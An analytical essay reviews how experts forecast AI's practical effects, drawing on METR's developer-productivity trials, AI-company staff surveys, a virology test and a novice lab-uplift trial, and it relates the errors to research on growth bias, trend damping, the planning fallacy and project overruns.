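*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported how long they had spent.

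The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. Both groups read a detailed description of the trial and earned more money for closer forecasts. The log error in the table compares the measured speed with the forecast speed.

| Who | Effect of AI on time taken | Implied speed | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | 1.64 times | −1.0 |
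| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 times | −0.9 |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 times | −0.6 |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 times | −0.6 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 times | |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is strong evidence that experts greatly overestimated how much time AI would save these developers, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down.

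The experts had some reason to be optimistic. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped developers up by 56% and 21%. But those experiments used set exercises. In the one with the 56% speed-up, developers wrote a very basic web server, and AI models' training data probably includes many of those. The projects in METR's trial averaged more than a million lines of code, and the participants knew them well. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they were most familiar with, which suggests that it added little to what they already knew.

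These projects' high standards also made AI less useful. In early tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a fix, but they tended to leave out documentation or tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count such a fix as a success, even though a developer would still have to finish it.

### How developers misjudged their own speed

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster, although by their own reported times it had slowed them down. They misjudged the difference AI made but were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

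That difference is hard to notice because a developer does each task only once. Someone who spends two hours and twenty minutes fixing a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken two hours without it. Tasks also vary in length by much more than 19%, so comparing days doesn't reveal the effect either.

In screen recordings, the developers wrote less code and searched less when they could use AI, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

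The misjudgment probably caused part of the slowdown. Developers were free not to use the AI on any task, so if they had judged its effect correctly, they could have avoided most of the lost time.

### Later tools, and the developers who stayed away

The slowdown applies only to early-2025 tools. In August 2025 METR (2026) began another trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, or about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

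METR thinks these figures are too low, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would save her 20 of 100 hours, but if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more of the developers keenest on AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

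METR's update includes no expert forecasts for this trial, so we can't tell whether experts had corrected their optimism. The machine-learning experts' earlier forecast of a 38% saving is at the edge of the returning developers' interval. If METR's sample missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, that forecast may have been only a year or so too early.

One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is in addition to any gain from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI. The result comes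 from a single task with a clear score, which is the kind of work AI does best.

### Staff surveys at AI companies

AI companies' own staff report much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

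Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that the gain was only about 1.55 times. It defined the gain as how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. It also criticized Anthropic for not explaining what its question meant, because people can mean very different things by "four times as productive".

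The most important distinction is between speed and value. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 30 hours and uses the other ten to build charts and tools that would have taken 60 hours by hand. All of this would take 100 hours without AI, so she is 2.5 times as fast. But if the charts and tools are worth only as much as four hours of her main work, her week is just 10% more valuable.

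Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed and 1.4 to two times for value, depending on the wording. Even the value answers may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time AI was slowing developers down in METR's trial, though the trial involved different people doing different work. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the trial had misjudged theirs.

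Output records offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as they had in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used a standard economic formula to estimate what this meant for research:

speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa found that the speed-up stays close to 2.8 whether or not code can substitute for a researcher's other work. If it can't, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding much more than eight times as productive, and they have more time for everything else. If it can, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same amount of code.

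The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy as before, useful code grew only 4.4-fold and the speed-up falls to about 2.1. Staff may also write more code that hardly matters, because writing it is easy or fun. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5, well above Redwood Research's guess but below the staff's.

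In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of labs' research that AI does. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This share is hard to convert into a speed-up because it doesn't show how long people would have taken to do the same work or how much that work was worth.

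Later evidence suggests that the most cautious estimates were too low or soon went out of date. Forecasters inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that by October AI was speeding up the company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 1.3 on a more conservative reading. Redwood Research's formula attributes two thirds of progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, and takes the research speed-up to be the staff's speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.7, and about twice as fast to speed it up by 1.3.

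Forecasters currently expect more growth. METR's respondents expected the value of their work to be 2.5 times what it would be without AI by March 2027, up from twice in March 2026. In Lifland and colleagues' August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled the speed of coding at leading companies, and that the extra speed would double every five months, which implies coding 3.6 times as fast as without AI by March 2027. He relied partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported gain rose from 1.25 to four times in seven months. If staff always exaggerate to the same degree, the rise is still real, but they may have begun to exaggerate more as the models became more impressive. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic within a year.

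### The virology test

In biology, experts have forecast both AI's score on a test and the practical help it gives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on why experiments have gone wrong.

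Most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. The researchers thought AI had probably also reached another of the survey's thirteen capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Participants had mostly expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040.

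The other capabilities may still arrive when forecast or later, but an error of five years or more is large for an event that was only a few months away. Epoch AI found a similar error in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents doubted that OpenAI's biological risk level would rise to "high" in 2025.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested such help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on a series of tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus,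 with no instructions beyond the goals. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison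 they had planned.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

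| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the AI group was five times too high, a log error of −2.4. Chance can't explain this, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was above that range.

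It is less clear that forecasters overestimated how much AI would *multiply* success. Their median forecast with AI was 2.3 times their median forecast without it, within the uncertainty of both the main result and the combined estimate. Part of their error was expecting novices to do better in general, with or without AI. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many people would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the ratio between their two forecasts, 1.3, was the closest to the measured effect.

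Unlike METR's developers, the novices with AI noticed that it was helping less than they had hoped. Over the eight weeks, they came to think it less useful, while the novices without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A failed experiment gives clear feedback, which may be why the novices with AI corrected their view and the developers did not.

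### Why a model can pass the test and not help the novice

In biology, experts expected the test result later than it came and overestimated the practical result. Software fits this pattern less well, because the AI Digest respondents also overestimated scores on a benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

| Field | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test | After 2030 | April 2025 | Under-forecast |
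| Biology | Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Over-forecast |
| Software | Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Over-forecast |
| Software | Time experienced developers save with AI, early 2025 | 38–39% | −19% | Over-forecast |

Different people made these four forecasts, which may explain part of the contrast. The contrast also rests on only one trial in each field.

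The contrast in biology still needs explaining, since the novices had models of about the same generation as the one that matched the virologists. A written test supplies a clear question and the facts needed to answer it, whereas the novices had to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials, so people with AI placed their first orders sooner but got them right no more often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and confirmed that the advice was frequently wrong. They conclude that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

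Their finding makes the trial a poor guide to newer models, which they found gave correct advice more often. If bad advice was the main problem, a repeat with these models could turn out quite differently. But this improvement, too, was measured on paper rather than in the lab, and hands-on skill may be the next obstacle.

Training was short in both trials. The novices had four hours of instruction in using AI models. Fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before, though Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In the laboratory, heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task with enough successes to make the comparison. More practice might have helped, but neither trial provides much evidence that it would have.

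### Current forecasts of biological risk

After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change in a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 points that one extra success among 77 people would add. The forecasters may have overcorrected, because a few months earlier their median forecast for mid-2025 models had been 27%, and models have improved a great deal since.

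They also forecast the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures cover outbreaks from any human cause, so the part due to AI would be smaller.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that experts in the 2025 survey also gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. They said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the written test. AI had met that condition by the time Parry and colleagues asked a new group a similar question, yet that group's first answer was still 0.3%. One likely explanation is that the groups differed, with superforecasters making up a larger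 share of the later one. The other is that a high test score seems less alarming once AI has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

Practical results now seem to affect these forecasts more predictably. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could offset most of an increase in risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

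These probabilities are very hard to check against events, because a year without an outbreak is almost equally likely whether the risk is 0.2% or 1.5%. The forecasts of 7% and 11% for future trials are much easier to check.

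## Why errors may run in different directions

In biology forecasts, experts underestimated AI's score on a virology test and overestimated how much AI would help laboratory novices. Several explanations could account for opposite errors like these, and they lead to different predictions. Research on forecasts of epidemics, building projects and solar panels can test some of them.

### Compounding growth

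People tend to underestimate quantities that multiply by a fixed factor in each period, a mistake called exponential growth bias. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, so that it grows 16-fold in two years. A forecaster who thinks it doubles every twelve months expects 4-fold growth, a quarter of the true figure, which is a log error of +2. After one year the log error would be only +1. If this bias were the main cause of errors, forecasts would be too low for fast-growing quantities, especially at long range, and about right for slow ones.

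Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and guess, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. The researchers gave half the participants the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time, which describes the same growth.

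| Growth | What students learned | True number | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% a day | 12,900 | 5,000 |
| Slow | Doubles every 8 days | 13,100 | 15,000 |
| Fast | 26% a day | 999,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast | Doubles every 3 days | 997,000 | 256,000 |

The students' median guess was 67 times too low for fast growth given as a percentage, but slightly too high for slow growth given as a doubling time. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it, since more than 80% of the students thought most of the others had guessed too low. Charts with a logarithmic scale may help more. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people's estimates were much more accurate with them.

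*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that the bias also affects people with advanced training in mathematics. But forecasters who do the calculation can avoid it, and it explains little of the record of AI forecasts. Cotra compounded her growth rates correctly in the Bio Anchors report, but her software forecast was too low because she chose too low a rate. The AI Digest revenue forecast also seems to have been calculated correctly from too low a rate. It is unclear why these forecasters chose such low rates.

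### Expecting fast trends to slow down

A more likely cause is trend damping, the habit of expecting steep trends to flatten. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) showed people charts of invented sales figures and asked them to mark the next eight points. People forecast too little growth when a series was steep and accelerating, and too much when it was shallow or already levelling off. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect about as much growth as they are used to seeing. An older theory, that people start from the latest figure and don't move far enough away from it, can't explain the forecasts that were too high, because it predicts that every forecast of growth will be too low.

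Assuming that a trend will flatten is usually sensible, because most growth eventually reaches a limit. Harvey and Reimers cite two forecasting competitions, with 1,001 and 3,003 real series, in which this assumption made statistical forecasts more accurate at longer range. But it makes forecasts too low when an unusually steep trend continues.

For example, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall leaves the cost at 77% of its starting level, while a 15% annual fall leaves it at 20%, so the average projection put the 2020 cost at nearly four times its actual level.

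The 2,905 projections came from only nine modelling teams, so their errors are far from independent, and modellers call them "projections" to signal that they are not meant as forecasts. Still, they were all too cautious. A likely reason, which Way and colleagues identify, is that such models often include a floor on costs or a limit on how fast companies can build. Modellers add these constraints to stop the model from choosing an impossibly fast expansion, but the constraints always make solar projections more pessimistic. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

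The same caution would have been right for most technologies. Way and colleagues note that, after inflation, the costs of the vast majority stay roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years. A modest forecast was therefore reasonable for a technology with no track record, but by 2010 solar costs had been falling for decades.

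In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked earlier forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The experts' ranges contained the true cost much less often than ranges from simple models based on past trends, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. The researchers suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, in which case the misses may have had one cause. One of them, Anadon, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies.

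Some experts extended a trend past its end, which damping can't explain. Chip engineers did this with clock speed, and the Metaculus crowd did it with counts of research papers.

### Projects with many steps

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error called the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days, but those who finished took 55.5. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted longer times generally took longer.

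Part of the problem may be that a project can be likely to miss its date even when each step is likely to be on time. Suppose a driverless taxi company needs working software, a suitable car, a permit, a depot and trained staff, and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A planner who looks at one step at a time will see none that is likely to be late. Each step would need about a 96% chance to make the overall chance 80%. In practice, one problem, such as a shortage of money, often delays several steps at once, which makes the overall chance higher than 33%, but never higher than 80%.

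A benchmark record, by contrast, needs only one success. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of beating the record this year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A forecaster who considers each laboratory separately may underestimate this chance because each one will probably fail. This difference may be the simplest reason forecasts have been too low for some test scores and too high for driverless taxis.

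Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, and the observers expected it to take longer than it did. If the same holds for AI, company leaders' forecasts should be too early and outsiders' too late. One reader doubted Dalrymple's plan to simulate a worm's brain because new PhD students' plans so often fail, and the reader was right. But outside analysts made some of the largest over-forecasts of driverless cars, so being an outsider doesn't guarantee caution. It may matter more whether the forecaster thinks about similar past projects. When Buehler and colleagues told people to connect their past experience with their predictions, their optimistic bias disappeared.

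Construction budgets are useful evidence about which projects go wrong. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the estimated and actual costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types, six of which are in the table.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
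| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this order to differences in modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit many times, and a fault in one unit has little effect on the rest. Most nuclear plants are custom designs with many interdependent parts. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) similarly argues that dependencies among components raise the risk of an overrun in large IT systems. Physical construction can't explain the order, because solar farms are large physical projects that cost about what their builders expect, while IT projects often involve little construction and cost far more than expected.

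According to Hurley, who described a Boston University study of 662 energy projects for the university, the average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. The study found that nuclear plants had the worst record, while solar projects often finished early or under budget.

Only 51% of the 11,011 projects studied by Flyvbjerg and colleagues went over budget, so a typical estimate was about as likely to be too high as too low. Much of the average overrun came from a minority of projects with very large overruns, especially in IT. Planners who want to avoid such overruns need to allow for very bad outcomes, which a small increase in every budget would not do.

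Companies have also installed solar power slightly faster than forecasters expected. Since 2011, the research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% below the amount actually installed, according to pv magazine. By contrast, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Both technologies need factories, land and money, but solar companies were repeating work they had already done many times.

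### Aiming at the measure

Developers work hardest on what they measure, so a test score can rise faster than the general ability it is meant to represent. They can train a model on problems similar to those in a benchmark, but training it on work that nobody has written down or scored is much harder. This could explain why models did well on the virology test but gave novices bad advice in the laboratory.

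Forecasters can allow for a gap between test scores and usefulness, so the gap is not itself a forecasting error. The AI Digest respondents tried to predict which tests companies would work on and publish scores for, and their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench.

If measured targets tend to exceed forecasts, revenue should too, because few numbers matter more to a company. This prediction fits the AI Digest result better than the common view does.

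Efforts to improve a measure help only when no physical limit prevents progress. The chip industry's roadmap set targets for both shrinking memory chips and raising clock speed, but companies beat only the memory targets, because faster processors got too hot.

### Fields without a steady measure

Forecasts may be more accurate when there is a trend to extend, as with solar prices, than when there is none, as with understanding how the brain stores memories. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel later judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were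 already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could see where they were heading.

The panel rated widespread business use of computers among Kahn and Wiener's best predictions and human hibernation among their worst. About 45% of all the predictions came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener had expected 90–95% to come true and were hugely overconfident.

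The list is poor evidence about under-forecasting, however. Something predicted "by 2000" that arrived in 1975 counts as a success, so only late arrivals count as errors. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) compares rates of change instead. Kay argues that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have expected too much in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

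Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, reviewed 40 technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs between 2001 and 2005. Only four had sales above $10 billion about a decade later. Eight technologies that the magazine had missed also had sales above $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing. Funk attributes these errors to too much attention to university science and too little to improvements in electronics and the internet, which had made the successful products possible.

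That verdict depends partly on when Funk stopped counting. One of the magazine's picks for 2001 was natural language processing, which Funk put at between $1 billion and $5 billion in sales. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are language models, had $100 billion in annualized revenue. The magazine had picked an important technology but was about two decades early in forecasting that it would change the economy "soon".

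Forecasts can succeed without a steady numerical trend. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) describes 17 predictions that experts made in 2001 about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. In 2017 another panel judged 15 of them close to correct or at least right in direction. That is a lenient standard, and the experts had missed three breakthroughs, but their record was still much better than Kahn and Wiener's.

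The most direct evidence on timing comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only two made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. A missing trend may therefore make forecasts less accurate without making them lean in either direction. (An event that never happens has no arrival date, so comparing dates leaves out some of the worst over-forecasts.)

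Older predictions give some support to the idea that practical effects are harder to forecast than technical progress. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans had predicted technology's effects significantly less accurately than technical changes, and that experts did little better than anyone else. But lower accuracy doesn't show that people expected the effects too soon.

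### Who forecasts, and when

Some forecasters benefit from being optimistic. Buehler and colleagues note that people who propose public projects may deliberately underestimate costs and timelines so that their projects get approved. Researchers can face pressure to be cautious instead. Gambhir, an expert interviewed by Quartz, said that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years. Solar costs fell by that much between 2010 and 2020.

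Incentives are probably not the main cause, because the same forecasters erred in both directions. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark results and overestimated the number of research papers, while the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress and overestimated carbon capture. Neither group had products to sell. Incentives are a better explanation for the most extreme and memorable forecasts, such as Musk's million robotaxis.

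The direction of an error also depends on the period, sometimes more than on the quantity being forecast. Intel's 1989 forecast of processor speed was too low, while Gelsinger's 2001 forecast, also from Intel, was several times too high. Sorting forecasts by the kind of quantity would put these opposite errors in one category. Most of the AI forecasts with known outcomes come from a few years of unusually fast progress, so their errors may reflect those years as much as the quantities being forecast, such as test scores or revenue.

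### What "kind of quantity" may stand for

The next table sorts some of the errors by two features that might matter more than the kind of quantity.

| Quantity | Steady trend beforehand | Large construction effort | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar costs, 2010–2020 | Yes, and it continued | Yes | Under-forecast |
| Solar installations since 2011 | Yes, and it continued | Yes | Slightly under-forecast |
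| Clock speed after 2003 | Yes, but it ended | No | Over-forecast |
| Research papers, 2021–2023 | Yes, but it slowed | No | Over-forecast |
| Carbon capture from air, 2024 | No | Yes | Over-forecast |
| Driverless taxi fleets | No | Some | Over-forecast |
| Best MATH score, 2022 | No | No | Under-forecast |

How a quantity is constructed doesn't predict the direction of the error on its own. When there was a steady trend, forecasts were too low if it continued and too high if it broke. When there was no steady trend, forecasts were too high for projects that needed many things to go right, and too low for a score that one good model could raise. The kind of quantity seems to be mainly a rough guide to these features, because one success is often enough to raise a test score, while deployment usually takes many steps.

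This is only a hypothesis, because the seven cases are few and were chosen after the outcomes were known. It also helps forecasters less than it seems to, since nobody knows in advance whether a trend will continue, though the number of steps is easier to judge.

Some errors may have no general cause. The 2022 MATH forecast was too low because Google published one result on the day of the deadline. pv magazine reports that none of 40 studies predicted a steep drop in solar prices after 2022, which followed a collapse in the price of polysilicon, the main raw material. One surprise like this is no reason to adjust the next forecast up or down. Solar forecasters' failure to expect the long fall in costs is different because they repeated it for years. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper, notes that many projections are still too pessimistic.

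Experts may be better at describing a technology than at forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. In a test on wind power and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. For driverless taxis, researchers could ask experts how many permits and local adjustments each new city requires, then look at how fast services with similar requirements have spread.
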